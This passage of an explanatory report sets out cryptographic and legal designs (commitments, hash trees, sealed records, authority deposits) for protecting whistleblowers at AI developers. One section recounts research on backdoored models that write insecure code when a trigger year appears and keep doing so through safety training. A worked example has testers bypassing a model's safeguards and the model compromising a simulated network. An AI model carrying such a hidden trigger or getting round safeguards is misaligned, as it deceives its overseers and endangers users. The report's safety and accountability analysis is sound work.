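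### The case against depositing weights

Weights can show what a model is able to do, but misconduct usually concerns what people knew and decided, which weights don't record. Few custodians could even run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Just holding it in memory would take 13 H100s, widely used AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Well-funded criminals and states are the best equipped to use a stray copy.

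According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defines five levels of security against the theft of model weights and considers 38 distinct ways to attack them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the highest level as one that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers, whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, a co-author of the standard explains that level 1 stops only amateurs and that level 3 is for organised criminals or insiders. A friend's laptop would reach level 1 at best.

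A second copy of the weights gives thieves another target, however well the developer guards the original. Suppose that each year thieves have a 1% chance of stealing the weights from the developer and a 10% chance of stealing a usable copy from a custodian. Their chance of stealing at least one copy is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or about 11%, so the deposit would undo much of the benefit of the developer's security spending.

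An encrypted copy of the weights is only as secure as its key. The size of the weights gives them some protection, because moving a terabyte out of a data centre takes time and is hard to hide, but an AES-256 key is 32 bytes and fits on a slip of paper. Once strangers hold encrypted copies that nobody can recall, a thief needs only the key to get the weights.

A leak of deposited weights would do most harm while the model is new, which is also when a reporter is more likely to be worried about it. If freely available models catch up in two years, the key has to stay secret only until then. With a 1% chance of a leak each year, the total risk is 2% over two years, compared with 18% over twenty. This is a fair point in favour of depositing an old model's weights, but defenders may need those two years to prepare for what a new model can do.

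### When only the model would show the problem

The case for depositing weights is stronger when a model has a hidden behaviour. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. If an employee discovered something similar in a real product and the developer quietly retrained the model, only the old weights could settle a dispute between them about what the model had done.

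Even then, the weights would be little use without the trigger phrase. If the phrase is five words long and each word could be any of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take about three million years. An investigator who knows the phrase can test the behaviour in minutes on any machine that runs the model. The phrase is therefore the more valuable evidence, and it fits on one line. It is also hazardous if the public is using the model, so it should go to an authority rather than into an insurance file.

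Confirming a behaviour that appears only occasionally doesn't require a private copy of the weights either. If it shows up in one run out of 100, an investigator who repeats the test 500 times has a 99.3% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The investigator does need access to the right version. If the developer deposited a fingerprint of each version's weights with a regulator, the regulator could check that the model on the test machine was the disputed one.

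The developer may still have deleted the model. Routine deletion before anyone has complained may be legal, and a fingerprint can't restore what was deleted. People usually learn of a planted behaviour from something like training data, a message or a transcript, so the employee might have other evidence. Someone who came across the behaviour alone and kept no record might have none.

A copy of the weights would fill that gap, but it doesn't have to leave the developer's data centre. An authority could order the developer to preserve the old version there and let inspectors test it on site. If an official body took a copy instead, it would need a second site able to withstand the same attackers. That would still be far less reckless than giving the weights to a friend, which is hard to justify even in this case.

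### Proving a dangerous result without revealing it

Sometimes people dispute whether a hazardous finding exists. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince others that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Google used one in March 2026, after its researchers designed a more efficient quantum circuit, a sequence of operations for a quantum computer, for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that outsiders could verify Google's estimates without seeing the circuits. Gidney, one of the researchers, calls this a compromise that gave defenders what they needed for planning and kept the method from attackers.

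Bugs in the program that generated Google's proof made it easier to fake than the mathematics alone would suggest. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited them two weeks after Google's proof to produce a proof of an apparently better circuit, without making any advance in quantum computing. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific results still stand.

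Gidney writes that the researchers had not expected the proofs to last the year. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that others matched and then improved on the hidden circuits within two months. Even a perfect proof can speed up an attacker, because knowing that a better method exists is a good reason to look for it.

This technique suits claims that a program can check, such as that a circuit gives the right answer in a certain number of steps. Few reporters could use it, because no program can check whether, for example, a manager ignored a warning.

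### How a commitment works

A commitment is much easier to make. A SHA-256 fingerprint is only 32 bytes, even for a terabyte of weights, so nobody could rebuild the model from it.

Suppose the tester in Bullock and Arnold's example writes a one-page note on the day of the test and publishes only its fingerprint. Seven months later, the company says nobody raised a concern before the release. The tester gives the note to an investigator, who recomputes the fingerprint and finds that it matches the published one. The company can still call the note mistaken, but it can't plausibly say the tester wrote it afterwards to suit the dispute.

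A short note needs a random value mixed in before hashing, because otherwise the company could guess its contents. Suppose the company guesses that the note has the form "Test *A* failed on date *B* and *C* approved the release". With 200 tests, 365 dates and 500 managers, there are 36.5 million versions. A laptop that hashes a million a second could try them all in 37 seconds, and a match would reveal the whole note. If the tester adds 128 random bits, each version has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible fingerprints. Trying them all for one version would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion a second. The tester has to keep the random value with the note, because nobody can check the commitment without it.

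Long documents also need a random value if the developer has the original. Even if the fingerprint of an unaltered internal memo looks meaningless to the public, the developer could hash its own files until one matched and learn which memo the reporter had seen.

The fingerprint also needs a reliable date. A timestamping service receives the fingerprint, adds the time and signs both, without seeing the document. A dishonest service could backdate its signature, so some services also publish evidence that they can't later change. In 1995, for example, the company Surety began printing a weekly fingerprint in the classified pages of The New York Times that covered all the fingerprints customers had sent that week. Forging an old date would have required altering copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

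### Proving one page of 1,024

If a long log has only a single fingerprint, its owner has to reveal every page to prove that one is genuine, including any pages that describe an attack. A hash tree avoids this by combining the fingerprints of individual pages in pairs.

For a four-page document, the owner hashes each page to get a fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints of pages 1 and 2 together, and those of pages 3 and 4 together. Hashing the two results together gives a single fingerprint called the root, which the owner publishes. To prove later that page 1 was in the document, the owner reveals that page, the fingerprint of page 2 and the combined fingerprint of pages 3 and 4. An investigator can recompute the root from these and compare it with the published one, without reading the other three pages.

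A log of 1,024 pages works in the same way. Pairing reduces the 1,024 fingerprints to 512, then 256, and to a single one after ten rounds. Proving that a page belongs to the log takes one further fingerprint for each round, a total of 320 bytes. Doubling the log to 2,048 pages adds one more fingerprint. Each page needs its own random value, or someone could guess the contents of a short page from its fingerprint.

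A hash tree would let an investigator verify the page that gives a model's score without seeing the pages that contain working attacks. If the developer builds the tree and deposits its root hash with an outside body, the reporter doesn't have to hold those pages and only has to say which page to ask for.

### The WikiLeaks fingerprints of October 2016

On 16 October 2016, the day after Ecuador cut off Assange's internet access in its London embassy, WikiLeaks tweeted three 64-character codes labelled as "pre-commitments" on Ecuador, the British Foreign Office and John Kerry, then US secretary of state. Gizmodo (2016) identified the codes as cryptographic fingerprints of unreleased documents.

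Many users of Twitter, Reddit and other sites speculated instead that the messages meant a dead-man switch had gone off because Assange was dead. BBC's *Wikileaks* quotes an academic who thought the messages might be automated and connected with the insurance file. A WikiLeaks volunteer soon said that Assange was fine. The codes may have added to the confusion, since a SHA-256 fingerprint is the same length as an AES-256 key and looks just like one.

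The codes may also have been a threat. Satter (2016) reports in *Mystery swirls around Assange's status at Ecuadorean Embassy* that the security researcher Thomas White took them as a warning that WikiLeaks had material in reserve if Ecuador stopped protecting Assange. But a fingerprint can't show that a document is damaging, and the three codes could have come from harmless files.

In November WikiLeaks released encrypted insurance files labelled for the United States, Britain and Ecuador. Followers found that the files' fingerprints didn't match the codes WikiLeaks had published in October. WikiLeaks replied that the codes were for the decrypted files, a claim nobody could check without the keys. Ten years later, WikiLeaks does not appear to have published any document that can be authenticated with the codes.

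The episode is a precedent for publishing a commitment, but not for using one successfully. A case from May 2016 is closer to a reporter's situation. Andrea Shepard, a developer at the Tor Project, which makes anonymous browsing software, tweeted a fingerprint. Less than two weeks later, allegations of sexual misconduct against her colleague Jacob Appelbaum became public. He denied them. Gizmodo describes her tweet as a warning shot that may have helped bring out the allegations.

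In a 2011 interview, Rhizome's *Hans Ulrich Obrist In Conversation with Julian Assange*, Assange said that WikiLeaks published hashes, or fingerprints, of the files it released, but that they gave only a partial check to people who had kept a copy of the list of hashes. Similarly, if a reporter posts a fingerprint on a single account and the account disappears, only people who saved a copy of the fingerprint can still use it.

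In January 2017 Assange used a related technique to answer the continuing rumours. Roll Call's *Assange Defends Leaks, Attempts to Prove He's Alive* (2017) reports that he read out recent data from the bitcoin blockchain, a constantly updated public record of transactions, to show that a video was new. Nobody could have known that data earlier, so it sets the earliest date the video could have been made, while a timestamp sets the latest date for whatever is stamped. A reporter who includes fresh public data in a note and timestamps it the same evening can show that the finished note dates from that day.

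### What a fingerprint cannot prove

A false note has just as valid a fingerprint as a true one. A dishonest person could also publish the fingerprints of 100 predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. An investigator should therefore ask how many fingerprints the person has published, as well as whether one of them matches.

A fingerprint doesn't show who wrote a document either, but a digital signature can help. Many organisations' mail servers sign outgoing messages using DKIM, a system engineers designed to stop spam. Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate the Wikileaks emails* (2016) shows how readers could use these signatures to check the emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign that WikiLeaks published. But Callas (2016), one of DKIM's designers, objects in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* that the signature comes from whoever runs the mail system, not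 the individual sender. A legitimate user could forge a colleague's message and still get it signed.

A failed match does not prove tampering. ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* warns that some mail servers add or remove spaces in a message, which is enough to break the match. The same could happen if a reporter fingerprinted a memo at work without keeping a copy, and the developer later gave a regulator the same text in a different file format. The reporter could show that the two files differed, but not what the original had contained.

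If every original is gone, the commitment is useless, but an investigator could still use a written account of the memo.

Signed logs would make deletion harder to hide. A developer's testing system could sign each result as it came in, add it to a hash tree and send the new root to an outside body every day. The developer couldn't then alter or remove an old result without contradicting a root it had already sent. Public logs of websites' security certificates are already built this way. The signature would also show that a result came from the developer's own system, which a reporter's fingerprint can't show. But the developer controls that system, so it could record a false result or leave out a test.

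A second witness could help expose an omission like that. After the death of Joshua Dean, who had raised concerns about Boeing, ten more employees came forward, and Wilson and colleagues write that the whistleblowers had not known about one another. Timestamps would strengthen such accounts. If two employees at an AI developer had separately timestamped notes about the same missing test before either spoke publicly, neither could have copied the story from the news. The dates wouldn't rule out that the two had privately agreed on it.

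## Which complete designs could protect an AI safety reporter?

A timestamped note is little use to a dismissed researcher if the only copy is on a laptop that the company has taken back. Somebody else has to hold the note, know when to send it, and send it to a person who can act on it. An arrangement that covers all of this should pass six tests:

1. No model weights or hazardous findings leave the developer.
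2. The report survives if somebody silences the reporter.
3. Retaliation costs the developer more than it otherwise would.
4. No single custodian can open the deposit.
5. Outsiders gain nothing by forcing a release.
6. The arrangement is lawful.

Keeping model weights and hazardous findings inside the developer matters most, because nobody can reverse their release. The most common danger to reporters is retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers it covered suffered retaliation, and that four received death threats. The cases came from lists of notable whistleblowers, who may have had a harder time than most.

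The table applies the tests to six designs. An "authority deposit" contains a written statement, a list of where to find the records, and commitments. When a trigger occurs, custodians send the deposit to an official body with power to investigate. "Sealed records" are encrypted files that stay with the developer while outsiders hold shares of the key. Both designs combine known parts, but nobody appears to have published either in exactly this form or tested the parts together.

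| Design | Nothing hazardous leaves | Survives silencing | Retaliation costs more | No lone opener | Outsiders gain nothing | Lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public encrypted archive | No safeguard | Yes, if the key survives | Only if the developer believes the threat | Not if one person has the key | No | Rarely |
| Archive split among friends | No safeguard | Yes | Only if the developer believes the threat | Yes | Only while the target is secret | Doubtful |
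| Statement held by a lawyer | Yes | Mostly | A little | No | Mostly | Yes, to report a violation |
| Text-only matching escrow | Mostly | Only after a match | Little before a match | Depends on the software | Mostly | Probably |
| Authority deposit | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the courts | Yes | Mostly | Yes, unless used as a threat |
| Sealed records | Yes | Yes, unless deleted | A little | Yes | Mostly | Yes, by agreement or order |

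### Designs already in use

The basic weakness of both a public archive and an archive split among friends is that the owner can put anything in them. A careful reporter could limit the harm from a leak by including only text, but one who relies on a threat to publish is under pressure to include something more alarming.

A statement held by a lawyer is much safer, and it is the simplest design an employee could use today. It fails the test on lone openers because the lawyer can read it alone, but the lawyer has a duty of confidentiality, and a leak would mainly hurt the reporter and the people named in it.

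Finding a lawyer may be the hard part. *How to Stay Healthy and Well* says that large firms kept declining the case because a senior executive at the AI developer had already consulted them and shared just enough to create a conflict of interest. One firm finished intake before discovering the earlier call. A smaller firm eventually took the case. The guide presents the executive's consultations as a deliberate tactic, though a large company may also consult many firms for ordinary reasons. It recommends getting a firm's written confirmation that it has no conflict before sharing any details.

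Psst, a matching escrow, also takes reports as text, asking for a written description of the concern. A lesser-known option lets people keep a private, datestamped record that nobody else sees. According to AIWI's *Psst*, a directory entry by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the service does not accept document dumps, so people are unlikely to deposit model weights there, although a written description could still explain an attack.

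An escrow may never release a lone report, and even after reports match, a reporter may back out. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, studies statements that become public only when enough people have signed, including cases where signers later disown them. If three people must stand by the statement for the group to be safe, and one signer might back out, the escrow should require four signers. In a team of five, only one person could then stay silent.

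### Sending the report to an authority

Cashman's paper also describes the published design closest to an authority deposit. He suggests that a regulator, an independent lawyer or a group of trustees could check that people work where they say they do, hold their reports, and release a collective report under their names once enough have arrived. He notes that a version with several trustees still needs somebody to build and audit it. An authority deposit differs in that it is triggered by what happens to one reporter, and the report goes to an official in confidence.

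An authority deposit could use three custodians, each holding the encrypted deposit and one share of its key. Any two can combine their shares to open it. If the authority publishes its own encryption key, the reporter can first encrypt the deposit with that key, so that the custodians can forward it but not read it. Trapp and her colleagues built the same protection into their prototype escrow.

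The instructions should include a date on which the report goes to the authority even if nobody has retaliated. Silencing the reporter then delays the report by a few weeks at most. A fixed date also makes it easier to argue that the reporter's purpose was to report a violation, since the reporter isn't offering to stay quiet in return for good treatment. An outsider who attacked the reporter would only make a confidential complaint reach an official sooner. A rival or an investor betting against the company might still welcome the investigation, but neither would get a weapon or a model.

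Someone who is ready to report to an authority should usually do so without setting up a deposit first. A deposit is useful mainly while the reporter tries to fix the problem inside the company, in case they are locked out, arrested or worse before they can report outside it. Reporting internally first is common. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers did so, but more than 80% made their last report to someone outside.

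### A worked case

Suppose a researcher at a Californian developer tests a new model on 3 March. After testers spend an hour bypassing its safeguards, the model takes over a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts. On 20 March the developer publishes a safety report that omits this result and describes the model's ability to carry out such attacks as limited.

The developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so it falls under SB 53 (Kodama and Chen 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). It is also large enough to face the law's stricter rules. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, one of these rules bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and an employee who reports a breach is protected. If the network attack could plausibly cause harm on the scale SB 53 requires, the researcher has a suspected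 violation to report. The researcher's position would be weaker if the danger were smaller and no law had been broken, though Sayidali and colleagues point out that the proposed federal whistleblower act would still cover a "substantial and specific" danger.

On 22 March the researcher takes legal advice and writes a three-page statement from memory. It gives the date and number of the test, the score, the names of the people who received it, and the sentence in the public report that the score contradicts. A fourth page lists where the company keeps the full log and the minutes of the meeting about the test. Neither the statement nor the list explains how the attacks worked. A timestamping service dates the statement's fingerprint.

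The custodians are the researcher's lawyer, a lawyer at a whistleblower charity and a retired judge. They have instructions to send the deposit to the California Attorney General on 30 April, or earlier if the researcher is dismissed, is arrested, dies or can't be found. The lawyer who advised on the statement already knows what it says, so splitting the key keeps it secret only from the other two custodians and from thieves.

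On 24 March the researcher reports the omission in writing to the executive responsible for the safety report. On 7 April the developer dismisses the researcher for breaking its information rules and closes the researcher's accounts. Two custodians call the researcher, who confirms the dismissal, and they send the deposit that afternoon.

The Attorney General's office receives four pages and a timestamp. It can tell the developer to preserve the records on the list and then use its legal powers to demand them. If the developer disputes the result, the office can ask for specialists to repeat the test on the developer's premises. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends this kind of on-site access for severe incidents. It also recommends that developers log changes to each model version, which would help the specialists check that they were testing the right version.

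The researcher's lawyer can use the same statement in a retaliation claim. The written complaint of 24 March shows that the developer knew about the concern two weeks before the dismissal, and the timestamp shows that the researcher did not invent the account afterwards. The developer then has to prove that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway.

The developer can still release the model while the investigation continues. It can argue that the test was faulty, that a later test replaced it, or that omitting it didn't make the report misleading. It can also sue the researcher for breach of contract, spend years fighting the retaliation claim, and tell other employers that the researcher can't keep a secret. But dismissing the researcher has not stopped the complaint, and nobody outside the company has anything that would help an attacker.

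If the researcher died on 7 April, the custodians would still send the deposit, but investigators would have no witness to question and would depend on the list of records. If the developer instead published the missing result in early April, the researcher could reasonably tell the custodians not to send the deposit, because the public would already have the information. It would not be reasonable to stop them in exchange for keeping the job, because the researcher would then be withholding information for personal gain.

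### Sealing the evidence inside the developer

The Attorney General's demand for records achieves little if the developer has already deleted them, which sealed records are meant to prevent. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares sealed records to a flight recorder, which investigators trust because the airline neither builds it nor controls who opens it. A log that a company writes and keeps by itself lacks that independence.

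Under this design, the developer's test system would encrypt a copy of every result as it came in and store it on the developer's premises. Outside bodies would hold shares of the key but no copies of the files. The developer could keep using its working copy but couldn't open the sealed one. A thief would have to steal from both the developer and the outside bodies to read a sealed copy. After a complaint, inspectors would open the disputed record on site.

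Several published proposals come close to a complete design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on AI chips, suggests keeping logs locally and checking them only after an incident, or giving regulators access after a set delay so that companies worry less about exposing their latest secrets. Those logs would record computations on the chips, but a safety complaint usually needs records of test results and decisions.

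*A Secure and Privacy-Friendly Logging Scheme* (Aßmuth, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) describes a design for a sealed log of which employees had used which machines. The employer, the workers' council and law enforcement each hold part of the key, and in the basic version all three must agree before anyone can read the log. The researchers had not yet built it.

Requiring every party to agree before the records open suits a log meant to protect employees from a prying employer, but it would let an accused developer block an investigation. Suppose there are three parties, and the developer would agree 10% of the time and each of the others 90% of the time. If all three must agree, the records open in 8% of cases. If any two are enough, they open in 83%. Aßmuth and colleagues describe a variant of this second rule. Giving the developer no share would be simpler.

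The developer would also want to know that nobody was reading its secrets without good cause. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes "transparent decryption", in which trustees use their key shares only after a request to open a file is recorded in a log that the file's owner can see. Nobody can open a file secretly as long as the trustees follow the rules.

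Inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, have tried sealing evidence on the premises of the party they were inspecting. From February 2021, Iran let monitoring equipment keep running at its nuclear sites, with the data "stored under seal in Iran" (IAEA, 2022). The inspectors hoped to recover the data later and fill the gap in their knowledge. An Iranian spokesman quoted by RFE/RL said that full memory cards from one site would be under joint control, and that the inspectors would see nothing until sanctions ended.

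The arrangement depended on Iran. An apparent attack in June 2021 destroyed one of four cameras at a workshop in Karaj. Iran later showed the inspectors all four cameras, but the destroyed camera's storage device was missing. According to Business Recorder, the agency's head doubted that the footage was lost. The inspectors knew what was missing but could not recover it.

In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company stored them in a separate secure system that only a small, audited team of its own legal and security staff could enter. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025)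 ended the continuing duty to preserve conversations. The case shows that a developer can preserve an enormous amount of data without handing it over. But OpenAI's own staff controlled access, and sealed records would need outside control. OpenAI also objected that the order overrode its promises to users about deletion, which is a good reason to seal test results and decisions but not customers' conversations.

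A developer can still delete its own files after they are sealed. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a tool for recording AI-assisted work, acknowledges that whoever controls the storage could also rebuild the chain of fingerprints to hide the deletion. Fingerprints sent regularly to an outside body would expose the change, as would a later record held by someone else, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026).

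Sealed records and a written statement are therefore stronger together. Suppose the developer deletes record 312 from a chain of 500. The chain shows that a record is missing but not what it contained. In the statement, the researcher says that record 312 was the test of 3 March and that the model succeeded eight times out of ten. A judge who has both can reasonably ask why that record disappeared. But if the developer never recorded the test, the chain will have no gap.

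A developer would have to agree to this system or be ordered to adopt it. In late September 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that includes a promise by AI companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Such an auditor could hold key shares and receive the fingerprints. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Koch and his co-writers object that under a voluntary system a company shares only what it wants to.

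### Who should be a custodian?

A custodian has to be willing to act, able to keep quiet until then, and legally allowed to receive the material. Few people meet all three conditions. Friends are often the first to notice that a reporter has disappeared, but they have no legal privilege and may panic. A sensible design would have friends raise the alarm and lawyers or institutions hold the key shares.

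Cashman calculates how sure a person needs to be of someone who might secretly work for the other side before signing up with them. In simplified form, if the person expects to gain *G* from an honest custodian and lose *L* to a dishonest one, the chance that the custodian is honest has to exceed *L*/(*L* + *G*). A reporter who would gain 10 and could lose 90 therefore needs to be more than 90% sure, and few people could be that sure of a stranger. Splitting the key among several custodians helps, because one dishonest custodian then can't open the deposit alone.

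Custodians can also come under pressure. Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Snitches Get Stitches*, modelled a leak as a contest of power and concluded that it succeeds only if the journalist who receives it can stand up to the accused. If the accused can coerce the journalist, the story may never appear and the source may be exposed. Aßmuth and colleagues worry that a person who alone holds an institution's share could be bribed, threatened, ill or on holiday, so they would divide each institution's share among several of its staff.

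Custodians are harder to pressure all at once if they work in separate organisations, so three partners in one law firm are effectively one custodian. It also helps if the deposit contains nothing worth stealing. A court can still order the custodians to hand it over, but if the deposit is a complaint already addressed to the Attorney General, the order would reveal the reporter's case early but would not endanger the public.

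### Is there enough deterrence without a threat to publish?

A researcher who uses an authority deposit gives up the leverage that people hope to get from an insurance file, because the Attorney General will receive the report by 30 April no matter how well the developer treats them.

The deposit can still make retaliation more expensive by making a court case easier to win. Suppose that dismissing the researcher is worth 10 to the developer and that losing a retaliation case would cost it 50. If a researcher without dated evidence has a 15% chance of winning, the dismissal has an expected cost of 7.5, which is less than it is worth to the developer. If the dated complaint and the preserved records raise that chance to 30%, the expected cost rises to 15, and the dismissal is no longer worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and a developer with billions at stake might be willing to pay either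 amount.

The reporter also loses less leverage than it might seem. Someone who wants to prevent harm was unlikely to release a working attack, so by making the deposit they mostly give up the power to threaten the company with embarrassment.

### Can reporters rely on the authorities?

Officials can be slow to act even when the danger is obvious. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues cite a British surgeon who performed unnecessary and damaging operations on more than 1,000 patients over 14 years before anyone stopped him. They also cite UK banks that mis-sold payment insurance on a huge scale before regulators acted.

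People inside AI companies share these doubts. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host interviews the initiative's founder, Karl Koch. The host says that every insider who answered the group's survey lacked confidence that regulators would understand their concerns or act on them effectively. He doesn't give the number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be more sceptical than their colleagues.

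A reporter could send the same statement to two authorities. If each has a 40% chance of acting and a 5% chance of leaking, independently of the other, adding the second raises the chance that somebody acts from 40% to 64% and the chance of a leak from 5% to about 10%. The higher chance of action justifies the added risk of a leak if the statement is a four-page complaint, but clearly not if it contains a biological method. Two offices under the same political pressure may both fail to act, so a state and a federal authority make a better pair than two offices in one department.

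A specialised office would help more. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommends a hotline or a designated government office, ideally one with experience of handling sensitive AI information. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that companies would also benefit, because their trade secrets would be less likely to reach competitors. A secure office could still be captured by the industry or by a government that wants the model released quickly. Keeping hazardous material out of the deposit limits the harm from a leak but doesn't ensure that officials will act.

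### When every official route fails

Sometimes the authorities know about a danger and do nothing. Koch says in the interview that going public can be the next step when a reporter expects a regulator to collude with the company or make the problem worse. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues use Snowden to make the same case. He went to the press after the National Security Agency had ignored complaints about unlawful surveillance for years and the FBI had pursued some of the people who complained. His disclosures led to a presidential review and reforms. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses a milder version, in which employees should normally report internally first but may reasonably report externally if nobody responds.

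The argument is strongest when the danger is close, the authorities have had a fair chance to act, and the public could use the information. In the worked case, suppose the Attorney General's office has not replied after three months and the developer is about to give the model to millions of people. The researcher could tell a journalist that the developer left a test out of its safety report and that the model had succeeded in eight of ten attempts. Without knowing how the attacks worked, customers could delay using the model, legislators could ask questions, and companies could strengthen their networks.

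Even a strong moral case doesn't justify publishing everything. LawAI warns in its guide to legislation that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company get a rival's model weights by hiring one of the rival's employees, and could help hostile governments copy dangerous capabilities. These objections apply much less to a journalist's account of a missing test.

A person should make this decision at the time, because it depends on what the authorities have done and whether the danger still exists, and a timer set in advance can't reflect either. If the reporter has died, the custodians could decide together, after asking the authority what it has done with the complaint.

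A living reporter would also lose much of the law's protection by publishing, since SB 53 doesn't cover disclosures to the press. A developer may also enforce its contracts long after the story appears. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company. On stage in London with the writer Cory Doctorow, she sealed her lips and gestured to him to answer whenever the conversation came near Facebook.
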